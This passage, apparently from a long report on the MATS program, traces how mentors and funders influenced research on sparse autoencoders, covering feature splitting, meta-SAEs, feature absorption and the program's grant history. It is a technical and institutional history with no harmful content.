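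The curriculum's influence is the hardest to assess. Two sprint projects on attention SAEs could easily have come from the same lectures, reading list and brainstorming sessions, or Nanda could have suggested attention to several trainees. The trainee who studied queries and keys doesn't say who proposed the topic. But one project by Sharkey's scholars, who didn't take part in Nanda's training phase, also dealt with queries and keys. By the winter of 2023-24, applying SAEs to attention was probably obvious enough that someone would have tried it without Nanda.

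Nanda's suggestion can explain why these two people worked on attention outputs, but not why the field took up the topic. Even for these two, it may be only part of the explanation. The paper cites a guide to attention heads that Kissane published online in 2023. If he wrote it before the sprint, Nanda may have chosen the idea to suit him, or Kissane may have picked it from several ideas because he already liked the subject.

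Neither the post nor the paper says that the pair had to accept the suggestion, and trainees could work on their own ideas. But they had two weeks to impress the person who had suggested it, and he would decide whether they could stay, so turning down his idea for an untested one would have been risky.

The credit to Nanda covers only the original idea. By June, SAEs had become so common that Kissane and colleagues no longer considered applying them to attention outputs their main contribution. They put more emphasis on what they had done with the SAEs, such as explaining the signal in the "Mary and John" circuit. The paper credits Kissane and Krzyzanowski with this work but doesn't identify who first proposed it. The questions about induction heads and the circuit were well known, so the scholars could have found them in the literature, in Nanda's reading group or in a conversation with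 either supervisor.

Nanda directly proposed at least one SAE project that winter, and it produced one of his stream's two SAE papers from that cohort. This corrects the impression, given by his public statements, that he steered trainees towards SAEs only through his teaching. The other pairs in the sprint may not have got their topics in the same way. If an experienced researcher's ideas are more likely to work within two weeks, Nanda's suggestions will make up a larger share of the projects that survived the sprint than of all the projects in it.

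## Tracing the papers on feature splitting and feature absorption

Kissane and Krzyzanowski stated publicly that Nanda had suggested their project. The credits in the papers on feature splitting and feature absorption are vaguer, and the paper that introduced the term "absorption" came from a different program. In 2023, one of Sharkey's scholars helped to show that SAEs work on language models. A year later, scholars of Nanda and Sharkey questioned whether the latents were basic units. At about the same time, a former MATS scholar supervised a team in London that found a reason to distrust the latents.

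### An early paper from Sharkey's stream

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They mostly studied the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a model reads and adds to. A training run took less than an hour on one graphics card.

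There were too many latents to read by hand, so GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, working from passages on which a latent fired. GPT-3.5 used the description to predict how strongly the latent would fire on other passages, and the latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. On average, SAE latents scored higher than the model's individual dimensions and than directions found by older statistical methods, though the advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer.

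The SAEs also lost information. When the researchers replaced one layer's activations in the smaller model with the SAE's reconstruction of them, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This is roughly the difference between choosing the next token from 25 equally likely options and choosing it from 40.

Two of their observations anticipated the later papers. One latent fired only on apostrophes but missed some, such as those in "I'll" and "don't," which other latents covered. They also found that accuracy fell smoothly as they made the SAE sparser, with no kink to indicate the right setting. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into parts.

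Sharkey told MATS applicants that the paper came out of a collaboration in the previous round, organized through the interpretability channel of EleutherAI, an open research group. The affiliations fit his account. Cunningham is the only author listed under MATS, and he shares first authorship with Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs, who are listed under EleutherAI. The acknowledgments credit MATS with having "greatly helped" Cunningham but don't mention it in connection with anyone else.

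"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" cites the 2022 report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge as its motivation, so Sharkey clearly influenced the topic. It's less clear that he did so as a MATS mentor. The bibliography gives 10 May 2023 as the access date for his report, but MATS lists the paper under Summer 2023, whose research phase began two months later. The project may therefore have started before that phase, and Sharkey's published idea may have attracted collaborators without him assigning it to anyone.

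### What happens when the dictionary grows

Cunningham's team had to choose how many latents to give each SAE, and the choice affects what the latents mean. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. This is called feature splitting, and it also happens in GPT-2 Small, where a latent for weekdays in an SAE with 768 latents splits into latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in an SAE with 49,152.

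Splitting would be harmless if a larger SAE simply gave a more detailed view, but many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs don't find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (its features can't be divided further).

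Bussmann and Leask had started by asking what the extra latents in a larger SAE are for. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, they compared latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. If a latent in the larger SAE had a similarity above 0.7 to any latent in the smaller one, they called it a reconstruction latent, because it mostly covered the same information. They called the rest novel latents.

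They then added latents from an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768, one at a time, and measured how well the smaller SAE reconstructed the activations:

| Type of latent | Reduced the error | Increased the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 | 879 |

Adding most of the reconstruction latents to the smaller SAE made its copy worse because they repeated information it already captured. The novel latents nearly always helped, and adding all 657 reduced the error by almost 10%. One of them fired on "make sure," and the smaller SAE had no similar latent. By these counts, novel latents made up 43% of the larger dictionary, although Bussmann and Leask put the share at about 35% in their text.

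The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete. This doesn't seem to be an accident of training, because when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a close counterpart. Bussmann and Leask also combined novel latents from several SAEs into one SAE. With 40,214 latents, this SAE reconstructed activations better than an ordinary one with 98,304, but it used far more latents at once. Less sparse SAEs usually have lower error, so this result doesn't show that the combined SAE was better.

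### Taking latents apart

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as if the larger SAE had combined them. Leask and colleagues explain this with colored shapes. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, and a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with nine latents can learn one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger SAE is sparser, but "blue square" isn't a more basic unit than "blue" and "square."

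To find out how common such combinations were, they trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 latents, and the meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct each one's direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

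The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. To test whether its decompositions made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents that made up a latent and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for random guessing.

These results are good evidence that many latents share parts, but weaker evidence that the meta-latents are the real parts, because the unexplained 45% of the variance may include much of what distinguishes one latent from its neighbors. The paper doesn't claim to have found canonical units. It reports that meta-latents closely resembled the latents of a small ordinary SAE, and it advises researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. In its tests on eight datasets, the best size depended on the dataset.

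### Who was behind the splitting papers

The 2025 paper by Leask and colleagues has no acknowledgments and doesn't mention MATS. It lists Leask under Durham University, and Bussmann and Michael Pearce as independent researchers. But MATS lists all three as scholars on the paper, and the earlier posts give their streams. Bussmann and Leask did the stitching work in Nanda's stream in Summer 2024. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) credits both Nanda's and Sharkey's streams. Pearce was one of Sharkey's scholars, so the project included scholars from both streams.

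This paper isn't among the 29 MATS interpretability papers counted. Nanda is its last author, so including it would make SAEs central to six of his twelve papers instead of five of eleven.

Neither post credits anyone with the original idea, but Bussmann and Leask credit Nanda with the advice to compare latents by their decoder directions, which the whole method depends on. They published on 13 July 2024, less than four weeks after the research phase began, so they had probably chosen the topic and started work during the training phase, when Nanda's influence was strongest.

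The meta-SAE work addresses a version of a question Sharkey may have contributed, since his list of ideas for applicants had included what a feature is and what researchers assume when they use the word. But *Towards Monosemanticity* had described splitting and speculated about true features, so any of the scholars could have found the problem there. The mentors' influence on this project is plausible but much less certain than Nanda's on attention-layer SAEs.

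### How a latent loses part of its meaning

Feature absorption is a less visible problem than splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) introduced the term for cases where a general latent fails to activate and a more specific one activates in its place.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as a direction p and the word "short" as a direction c, where p and c are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation for "sun" contains p but not c, while the activation for "short" is p + c because "short" starts with S.

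An SAE with a latent for each direction can reconstruct "short" perfectly by activating both at strength 1, which gives a sparsity penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. But the SAE can also turn the second latent's direction towards p, so that it points along p + c. That vector has length √2, so a decoder column of length one along it can reconstruct the word perfectly with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, and the general latent can have zero activation. This reduces the penalty from 2λ to about 1.41λ.

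The loss on "sun" is the same as before, because the general latent is still the only one that fires, so the new arrangement has a lower total loss whatever the size of λ. A researcher who looks at the general latent will see it fire on "sun," "snake" and "seven," and probably conclude that it detects words starting with S.

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version in which absorption varies by degree, from δ = 0 (none) to δ = 1 (complete). On "short," the general latent fires at 1 − δ, and the specific latent's direction becomes c + δp. They allow that direction's length to exceed one, so the penalty on "short" is λ(2 − δ), which falls to λ. If the length must stay at one, as in most SAEs, the penalty is λ(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) instead. This also falls as δ rises, from 2λ to 1.41λ, so training still favors absorption, but the reduction is smaller.

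The argument depends on the specific feature never appearing without the general one. The team tested this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When one feature appeared only alongside another, absorption occurred. Letting the general feature vary in strength, or letting the specific one appear alone 5% of the time, produced partial absorption, in which the general latent fires too weakly. The table shows the activations when both features are present at strength 1.

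| Case | General latent | Specific latent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Complete absorption | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| General feature varies in strength | 0.22 | 1.27 | 1.49 |
| Specific feature sometimes appears alone | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.72 |

The sparsity penalty also produces the "blue square" latent, because one combined latent incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains and looks normal on most examples.

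### The first-letter experiments

Spelling is a convenient test of absorption because the right answer is always known. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model, to name the first letter of a word after seeing a few examples. They recorded the model's activations on the word and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for one direction in the activations. The probes showed how much information about the first letter the activations contained, which provided a standard for the SAEs.

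They then took the SAE latent most similar to each probe and tested it as a detector for that letter. They did this for more than 200 SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. None performed as well as the probes. In very sparse SAEs, the latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In less sparse ones, they missed fewer words but gave more false positives.

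One SAE had a latent, number 6510, that detected words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. One of the words it missed was "short." In a test prompt, it fired on other S words but not on "short," where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fired instead.

Latent 1085's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activations. Removing latent 1085 from the activations hurt the model's ability to give the first letter far more than removing any other latent. After the team stripped out the part of the latent that pointed along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect, so the model was evidently using the spelling information in the "short" latent.

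The researchers also had to distinguish absorption from ordinary splitting. Another SAE had one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and one for words starting with an uppercase "L," which together covered the same words as a general latent. Such splits cause little trouble because a researcher can find both latents. To account for them, the team added latents to a classifier one at a time and counted an extra latent as part of a split if it improved the F1 score by more than 0.03.

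They counted a word as absorbed only if it passed several tests:

- The probe recognized the letter, but none of the main latents for that letter fired.
- Removing one particular latent had a much larger effect on the answer than removing any other.
- That latent pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction.

The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. If the probe recognizes 1,000 S words and 50 pass the tests, the rate is 5%. Chanin and colleagues plotted the rates by layer and sparsity and gave no overall average. Sparser SAEs and those with more latents had higher rates, and the team found some absorption in every SAE it tested. These included SAEs it had trained on two other small models, and some of those SAEs enforced sparsity with a different method.

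The true rates are probably higher. The tests miss words where several latents share the absorbed direction, and they miss partial absorption entirely because they require the main latents to be inactive. They also don't work beyond layer 17, by which point the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

The experiments concern first letters and don't show how often absorption affects concepts that matter for safety. But a "deception" latent that missed certain kinds of deception would be a serious problem for someone who relied on it to monitor a model. They would be unlikely to notice by reading the passages on which the latent fired, because those passages wouldn't include the missed cases.

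### Attempts at a remedy

The results suggested that changing an SAE's size or sparsity wouldn't be enough to eliminate absorption. Chanin and colleagues were particularly hopeful about extensions of meta-SAEs, the method that Nanda's and Sharkey's scholars had just introduced.

In 2025, Bussmann, one of those scholars, tried a different approach with Noa Nabeshima, Adam Karvonen and Nanda. They proposed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, which contain two or more nested dictionaries of increasing size. Each dictionary is trained to reconstruct the activations on its own.

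The example of "short" shows why this should help. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the general latent p but no latent for "short." If p doesn't fire on "short," the small dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is 2. If p fires at strength 1, the error is only 1. Not firing still lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ, but it now raises the reconstruction error by 1, so it reduces the total loss only if λ is greater than about 1.7. In their experiments with artificial data, Chanin and colleagues used a λ of 0.00003.

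The protection works only if the general latent is in a smaller dictionary than the specific latent. If both are in the smallest dictionary, the SAE can reduce the penalty as before. Researchers would also have to choose several dictionary sizes instead of one, which is awkward if no size is correct.

Researchers were still working on absorption in 2026. In *C²R* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues blame both splitting and absorption on SAEs handling each activation separately. The usual loss does not discourage an SAE from representing "starts with S" with one latent for "sun" and another for "short." They add a term to the loss that rewards consistency across examples. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposes another change to training and cites both the absorption paper and Matryoshka SAEs.

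### Bloom's path from scholar to supervisor

*A is for Absorption* was not a MATS project. The researchers explain in a post about the paper that they did the work for London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs in 2024, supervised by Joseph Bloom. The paper's acknowledgments mention only LASR. A 2024 workshop version had five authors. The later paper lists all five under LASR and adds a sixth, Satvik Golechha, as an independent researcher. None of the six gives MATS as an affiliation there.

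Nanda and Conmy mentored Bloom at MATS in Winter 2023-24, but he was working at Decode Research by the time he supervised the LASR team. The team's main experiments used Gemma Scope, which came out in August 2024, five months after Bloom's research phase in Berkeley ended.

He had also stayed in touch with his former mentor's stream. He co-authored the meta-SAE post, published on 24 August 2024, and *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), the workshop version of the stitching project. The meta-SAE work had found a "capital E" component inside the Einstein latent, which is what absorption would produce. Chanin and colleagues cite this example, so they knew about it by the time they wrote their paper, but they may have begun their experiments earlier.

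Chanin and colleagues also had reasons to study the problem that were unrelated to MATS. Anthropic had described feature splitting in 2023, and its researchers had since reported that latents missed more examples than expected. Chanin and colleagues cite three earlier works that had found latents to be poor detectors of the concepts they seemed to represent. Two were from Anthropic, and the third was the attention-layer paper, which Bloom had worked on as a scholar.

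Nanda and Conmy may therefore plausibly have influenced the absorption paper through Bloom. They had mentored him on SAEs only months before, and he then supervised newcomers on the same method. But nobody on the team has publicly credited Nanda, Conmy or even Bloom with the idea. A team member could have proposed the project and Bloom could have helped as supervisor. Chanin, the first author, knew the tools well enough to co-author SAELens, the software the team used to train SAEs on artificial data.

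MATS probably did more to prepare Bloom to supervise such a project than to determine its subject. Without him, the LASR team might have chosen something else. Someone would probably have discovered absorption soon anyway, because anyone who compared latents with a reliable probe could have noticed the missing words, and Anthropic was already looking into the problem.

Nanda's team also influenced the project without any mentoring, through Gemma Scope, which Nanda and Conmy helped create. It let the LASR researchers test hundreds of SAEs without having to train them, and researchers with no connection to MATS could use it too.

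LASR also influenced MATS mentors and alumni. Bussmann and Karvonen, who had both been in Nanda's stream in Summer 2024, worked with him on Matryoshka SAEs to try to solve feature absorption, a problem that a LASR team had named.

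## What grant records and funders' statements show

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, provided most of the funding for scholars' places in MATS in 2023 and 2024. Funders clearly affected how many scholars MATS could take, and probably had some effect on which of them continued after the Berkeley phase. They may also have influenced the choice of mentors, but there is no known public record of a funder asking MATS or its scholars for research on sparse autoencoders.

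### Open Philanthropy's grants

Until mid-2024, Open Philanthropy's money for MATS went to two other non-profits. AI Safety Support paid the scholars' stipends. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) presumably covered much of the rest, such as staff and offices. Open Philanthropy had already supported MATS in November 2022, and its later awards were:

| Award date | Recipient | Grants | Amount | Cohort |
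|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | AI Safety Support | 3 | $1,240,840 | Summer 2023 |
| June 2023 | BERI | 1 | $428,942 | Summer 2023 |
| November 2023 | BERI | 2 | $2,641,368 | Not stated |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Support | 1 | $732,631 | Winter 2023-24 |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | 2 | $2,381,609 | Summer 2024 and Winter 2024-25 |
| June 2024 | MATS Research | 2 | $3,382,029 | Summer 2024 and Winter 2024-25 |

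Some of these awards could overlap, so adding them up without checking is risky. The June 2023 awards don't overlap. Open Philanthropy has one page for the AI Safety Support grants and another for the BERI grant, and on each it mentions the other funding as separate.

The November awards are probably separate too, although neither page mentions the other. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists the larger one in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023). Open Philanthropy lists the smaller one, which is about what AI Safety Support would have needed for stipends. Scholars received $30 an hour that winter, or $12,000 for ten weeks of 40 hours, which comes to $756,000 for 63 scholars.

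The 2024 awards are harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) and Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) cover the same two cohorts, and both describe their grants as following the support of November 2023. The June grants went to MATS Research, the program's own organization, and might have replaced the May ones, but stipends are again a better explanation. At the winter's rate, stipends for the roughly 167 scholars in the two cohorts would have cost $2.0 million, not far below the $2.4 million that went to AI Safety Support.

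The awards total $10.8 million if they are all separate, or $8.4 million if the June 2024 grants replaced the May ones.

Open Philanthropy's support doubled between June and November 2023, from $1.7 million to $3.4 million, while the number of scholars rose only from 60 to 63. Some of the increase probably paid for things other than scholars' places, so dividing an award by the number of scholars doesn't give the cost per scholar. In its appeal for donations, MATS mentioned a recent Open Philanthropy grant that covered 12 months of running costs but not another cohort. This may have been one of the two November grants to BERI, since no cohort was named in that award.

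### Manifund and Tristan Hume

MATS also raised money on Manifund, a website where anyone can donate to a project. Selected people, called regrantors, make grants there from budgets that other donors provide. According to Manifund, an anonymous donor funded five of these budgets in 2023, each up to about $400,000, and Manifund funded 11 more of about $50,000 each.

MATS thanked Open Philanthropy, DALHAP Investments and its Manifund donors for making the winter 2023-24 program possible, and singled out one regrantor, Tristan Hume. Manifund listed his job as interpretability at Anthropic in an older list of people on its site. By 2026 he was leading Anthropic's performance optimization team, according to Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*.

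The donations went to Kidd's Manifund account, whose transaction list shows amounts but not donors. MATS received nine donations before Kidd withdrew their exact total, $190,178. One was for $150,000, and the next largest was for $17,533. The largest private donor on Manifund gave $25,000 in all of 2023, and the smaller regrantors didn't have $150,000 to give, so the $150,000 almost certainly came from one of the five regrantors with large budgets. Hume is the only regrantor MATS thanked by name, so the donation was very probably his.

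A later $80,000 donation could also have been Hume's, but there is less evidence for that. Together the two donations make up about four-fifths of the roughly $290,000 MATS has received through the site.

Hume explained his support in a comment that also appears on his Manifund profile, saying that the people he had met at MATS impressed him. He gave the example of Marius Hobbhahn, whose interpretability research at MATS had helped inform the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team and who had then co-founded Apollo Research.

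Hume was more specific about methods in the summer of 2023, when he and two other regrantors gave $310,000 to Apollo, where Sharkey worked. In Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, he said that published work by Hobbhahn and Sharkey had "significantly contributed" to Anthropic's research on dictionary learning, which includes SAEs. *Towards Monosemanticity* came out that October, so Hume valued the method before it became popular.

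No other known funder of MATS came as close to connecting a grant with SAEs. But Hume was explaining why he trusted two researchers, not asking them to do specific work. He was at least as enthusiastic about Apollo's plan to test models for dangerous capabilities. He also liked that Apollo could hire people in London who would have trouble getting an American visa. MATS had asked Manifund donors for general support, and Hume didn't publicly attach any conditions to his gift.

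### How many places the money bought

Donors had the most direct influence on the number of places. MATS reported that the Manifund donations paid for 8.5 additional scholars in Winter 2023-24, at $22,400 each, which matches the $190,178 Kidd withdrew. If the $150,000 came from Hume, he paid for 6.7 of them.

Hume's funding can't have changed the mix of research much. Even if all 6.7 places had gone to interpretability, removing them would have lowered the field's share of scholars only from 44% to 38%. If MATS divided these places among fields in the same way as the rest, Hume paid for about three interpretability scholars.

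MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour that winter after alumni said they would have come for less. It estimated that the cut let it accept about 18 more scholars, twice as many as the Manifund donors paid for.

Funding could also determine whether a mentor took part. While MATS was raising funds for Summer 2024, Kidd wrote on its Manifund page that he hoped to announce more mentors as funding came in. An additional scholar cost $24,400 by then, and MATS put the cost at $35,000 in a later appeal for Summer 2025. In these appeals, MATS asked donors to fund additional scholars but didn't invite donors to choose a topic.

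Kidd also argued that several funders let MATS support a wider range of research. That would be true if MATS gave its first places to established fields and used extra money for less common ones. In that case, a larger budget would have reduced interpretability's share. But MATS didn't publish a list of the mentors it would have dropped with less money, so there is no way to check.

### Funders' opinions of mentors

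MATS's budget depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for its mentors, so a mentor whom funders liked could help it raise money for a larger program. This gave MATS a reason to choose such mentors even if no funder told it to.

Kidd described the relationship in more detail to Jacob Haimes on the podcast Into AI Safety. He said that in the early days, MATS and its grant managers at Open Philanthropy talked a lot more about the kinds of research Open Philanthropy wanted to support. MATS was fairly unknown then, and Kidd thought his PhD and personal connections with grantmakers had helped.

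Kidd tried to work out how Open Philanthropy made its decisions so that MATS could copy the process and improve on it. MATS assembled a committee of experts whom Open Philanthropy had consulted or would consult, and based its choice of mentors on their advice. Open Philanthropy liked the system and gave MATS more money over time.

Haimes called this a red flag, or maybe an orange one, because MATS seemed to be choosing its mentors based entirely on how it got its funding. Kidd replied, "Not at all." He said that Open Philanthropy had trusted MATS's process for at least two and a half years, and that MATS didn't consult it about mentors. He compared MATS to a regrantor, who decides how to spend somebody else's money.

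This is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy chose the mentors, but it doesn't rule out a less direct influence. If MATS picked advisors whom Open Philanthropy respected, the mentors would tend to be people Open Philanthropy liked, even if no one there expressed an opinion.

The mentors could also have influenced Open Philanthropy. Nanda and Sharkey, two of the main interpretability mentors, were among the advisors for Winter 2024-25. If Kidd's description of the committee applies to them, Open Philanthropy was already inclined to listen to them, and some of its apparent preferences may have come from them.

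Kidd's dates are uncertain. He used the name that Open Philanthropy adopted in late 2025, so "two and a half years" would go back to about the middle of 2023. But in its report on Winter 2023-24, MATS still described the advisory board as a plan. Kidd may have been including the informal advice that MATS took from experts before it had a board. It is therefore unclear how much Open Philanthropy's opinions of mentors mattered in the winter when Nanda's scholars took up SAEs.

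The grant dates support Kidd's account of the later period. Open Philanthropy had awarded money for Winter 2024-25 by June 2024, apparently before MATS assembled the advisors who would choose that cohort's mentors. It could have guessed that some mentors would return, but it can't have approved the final list. Open Philanthropy also made awards in November 2023, but people were already applying to particular mentors that month, so it could have known who most of the mentors were.

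Kidd thought some other funders had been more selective about the research they wanted MATS to support. He named Longview Philanthropy and, less confidently, the Navigation Fund. He said these funders try to fill gaps left by Open Philanthropy and struggle to find any. He gave no example of a mentor or topic they had refused. A funder looking for gaps would have had little reason to pay for more interpretability in 2024, when MATS itself thought it had too much, but this is a guess.

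MATS also chose mentors more carefully as its funding grew. When Kidd first selected mentors in 2022, he mostly picked researchers whose writing had influenced him or who worked in the same offices. He later found this arbitrary, and when MATS got funding for 60 scholars, he began to worry about steering the field in the wrong direction.

Open Philanthropy's judgment also affects how MATS measures its success. Kidd told Haimes that Open Philanthropy's funding decisions were one imperfect sign of which organizations mattered, and so of whether alumni had gone to good ones. If MATS changes its selection to produce more alumni who join organizations Open Philanthropy funds, it will move closer to the funder's priorities without being told to.

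### Money for one mentor's scholars

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another Manifund regrantor, gave $400,000 for computing and other expenses on language model alignment experiments that Ethan Perez was supervising with MATS scholars.

Perez contacted Aschenbrenner to say that the projects were badly short of computing power. Aschenbrenner gave $200,000, and another $200,000 two months later after seeing the projects' progress. Manifund published his reasons. He thought the research directions were worthwhile, but also put a lot of weight on Perez's enthusiasm for them.

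The grant was more than twice the total Manifund donations that paid for winter places, and it is the clearest case of a funder influencing what MATS scholars could do. But Perez already had the projects and asked for the money himself, so the grant seems to have strengthened a mentor's plans without replacing them.

Nanda's scholars needed such a donor less. Kissane and Krzyzanowski trained their first SAE overnight on a single graphics card, so nobody could have stopped that project by refusing to pay for computing. Funders could therefore have had only limited influence over small SAE projects once a scholar had a place in MATS.

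### The Long-Term Future Fund and the extension phase

Scholars who wanted to stay on after the research phase themselves had to think about funders, and many applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals as well as organizations. The fund had also supported MATS directly. *April 2023*, a report on the fund's grants (Bergal, 2023), lists $316,000 for the program in June 2022.

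In the winter of 2023-24, 42 scholars asked the fund to support them during the extension phase, and it agreed to support 30. Another five already had grants they could use. MATS counted outside funding in a scholar's favor because it provided an independent opinion of their research. Of the 50 scholars who applied for the extension, MATS had accepted 36 by the time it published its report.

Outside money went to 35 scholars, and 36 got in. The two groups weren't necessarily the same people, and admission also depended on research plans and mentors' endorsements. Still, it seems likely that few scholars got in without a grant, which would have given the fund considerable power over who continued.

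This could have affected which projects became papers, since scholars used the extension to prepare their research for publication. Kissane and Krzyzanowski's paper, for example, came out in June 2024, during the extension phase. MATS didn't report the topics of the 12 scholars the fund turned down, so there is no way to tell whether the fund favored or disfavored SAE projects.

The fund also influenced how scholars presented their work. MATS modeled the research plan on the fund's application form, and Thomas Larsen, one of the fund's grantmakers, held a workshop on how the fund made decisions. At the start of the program, 69% of scholars lacked confidence in their ability to apply for a grant, but by the end 82% felt confident.

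Scholars who knew what the fund would ask may have avoided projects that were hard to justify, but Nanda's successful pairs had already chosen theirs in December.

### Grants before scholars and mentors arrived

Some grants may have affected MATS by helping people who later joined it. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher and MATS mentor, gave $100,000 from his Manifund budget to Jesse Hoogland, whom he had previously mentored. The grant was for a project on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms in a neural network during training. Kidd added $20,000 from his own regrantor budget.

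Hoogland became a MATS mentor that winter, so the grant may have helped create a new interpretability stream, although he might have become a mentor without it. The donors included a MATS mentor and one of the program's leaders, so the grant was hardly outside pressure. The project also had a different focus from SAE research.

Joseph Bloom's project moved far from what a donor had paid for. In July 2023 the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch gave him $25,000 for six months of research, and a private donor added another $25,000. Nanda had highly recommended Bloom. Manifund announced the project as "Trajectory models and agent simulators," which doesn't suggest an interest in SAEs.

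Bloom then joined Nanda's stream for the winter and trained SAEs. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* credits the grant with helping him release SAELens and work with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope.

Funders can look more interested in SAEs in retrospect than they were at the time. Abramovitch had backed a promising researcher on another subject before SAEs became popular, but someone who read only the later account might conclude that he had paid for SAE tools. Similarly, Neuronpedia received $2,500 when it was still an idea for a game and later became widely used in interpretability research.

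### What silence can prove

Open Philanthropy doesn't mention SAEs on its pages about these MATS grants. From November 2023, it mentions interpretability only in a standard description of the program, which also lists alignment and governance. But MATS wrote after that winter that it had historically focused on technical research to the exclusion of governance, so the description is a poor guide to what the grants funded.

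Open Philanthropy classified the 2024 grants as capacity building, which it had described in June 2023 as growing the community of people focused on global catastrophic risks. The label suggests it mainly wanted to increase the number of capable people, though it could have had preferences about what they studied.

The grant pages are only a paragraph or two long, so their omissions prove little about private conversations. Kidd recalled discussions with Open Philanthropy about the kinds of research it wanted to support, but the pages don't mention them. If a grant manager had asked for SAE projects by email, the public would probably never have found out.

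The grant pages are better evidence that Open Philanthropy did not formally reserve any of the money for interpretability. It described each award as support for the program, and it would probably have described a restricted award differently.

An omission on Manifund is stronger evidence because the site publishes each grant's regrantor, its size and the reasons for it. Aschenbrenner named the mentor and the kind of research he was funding. Hume could have been equally specific about SAEs in his comment on MATS, but he wasn't. He may still have said more in private, and Manifund advises people to use other funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, for grants that aren't suitable for publication.

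The timing of the grants is stronger evidence than the funders' silence. When Open Philanthropy made its June 2023 grants, SAEs were still a specialist interest. By the November awards, *Towards Monosemanticity* had been out for only about a month, and Nanda's trainees were starting a course that already covered the method. A funder would have had to act very quickly to have prompted their interest.

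In 2024 MATS planned to reduce interpretability's share of its research, yet the share of its interpretability papers that centered on SAEs rose that summer. Decisions about how many scholars to support, or how to divide them between interpretability and other fields, can't explain a change within interpretability. A funder could have caused it only by favoring particular interpretability mentors or projects.

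## Comparing streams, programs and years

MATS's interpretability streams depended largely on the same funders, so funders are unlikely to explain the differences between them. Comparing streams is the closest thing to an experiment on mentors, though a poor one, because applicants chose their mentors and mentors chose their scholars. It can still rule out some explanations that the history of a single paper leaves open. Comparing years can also help, because MATS changed its policy on interpretability and Nanda changed his mind about SAEs.

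### Three streams in 2024

Garriga-Alonso told later applicants what his 2024 scholars had worked on. His statement for MATS lists five projects:

- InterpBench, the benchmark made of networks with known circuits;
- a benchmark for testing whether SAEs recover the features a model really uses;
- stricter tests of explanations;
- a repeat of existing interpretability research on Mamba, a type of language model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention;
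- a search for plans inside a network that plays Sokoban.

The first four check existing methods or results, or extend them to a new kind of model. Garriga-Alonso had done similar work before he joined MATS, helping to develop both Causal Scrubbing, which tests an explanation by swapping out whatever it treats as irrelevant, and a way to find circuits automatically. His scholars' projects therefore continued his research, much as Kissane and Krzyzanowski's had continued Nanda's.

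The Sokoban project was closer to his interest in planning. The team found that the network represents a plan that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network often moves in cycles without making progress, which gives it more time to compute.

The table compares his stream with Nanda's and Sharkey's in the Winter 2023-24 and Summer 2024 cohorts. The last column uses the earlier count of papers by last author.

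| Mentor | Earlier research | Topics of scholars' papers | SAE papers |
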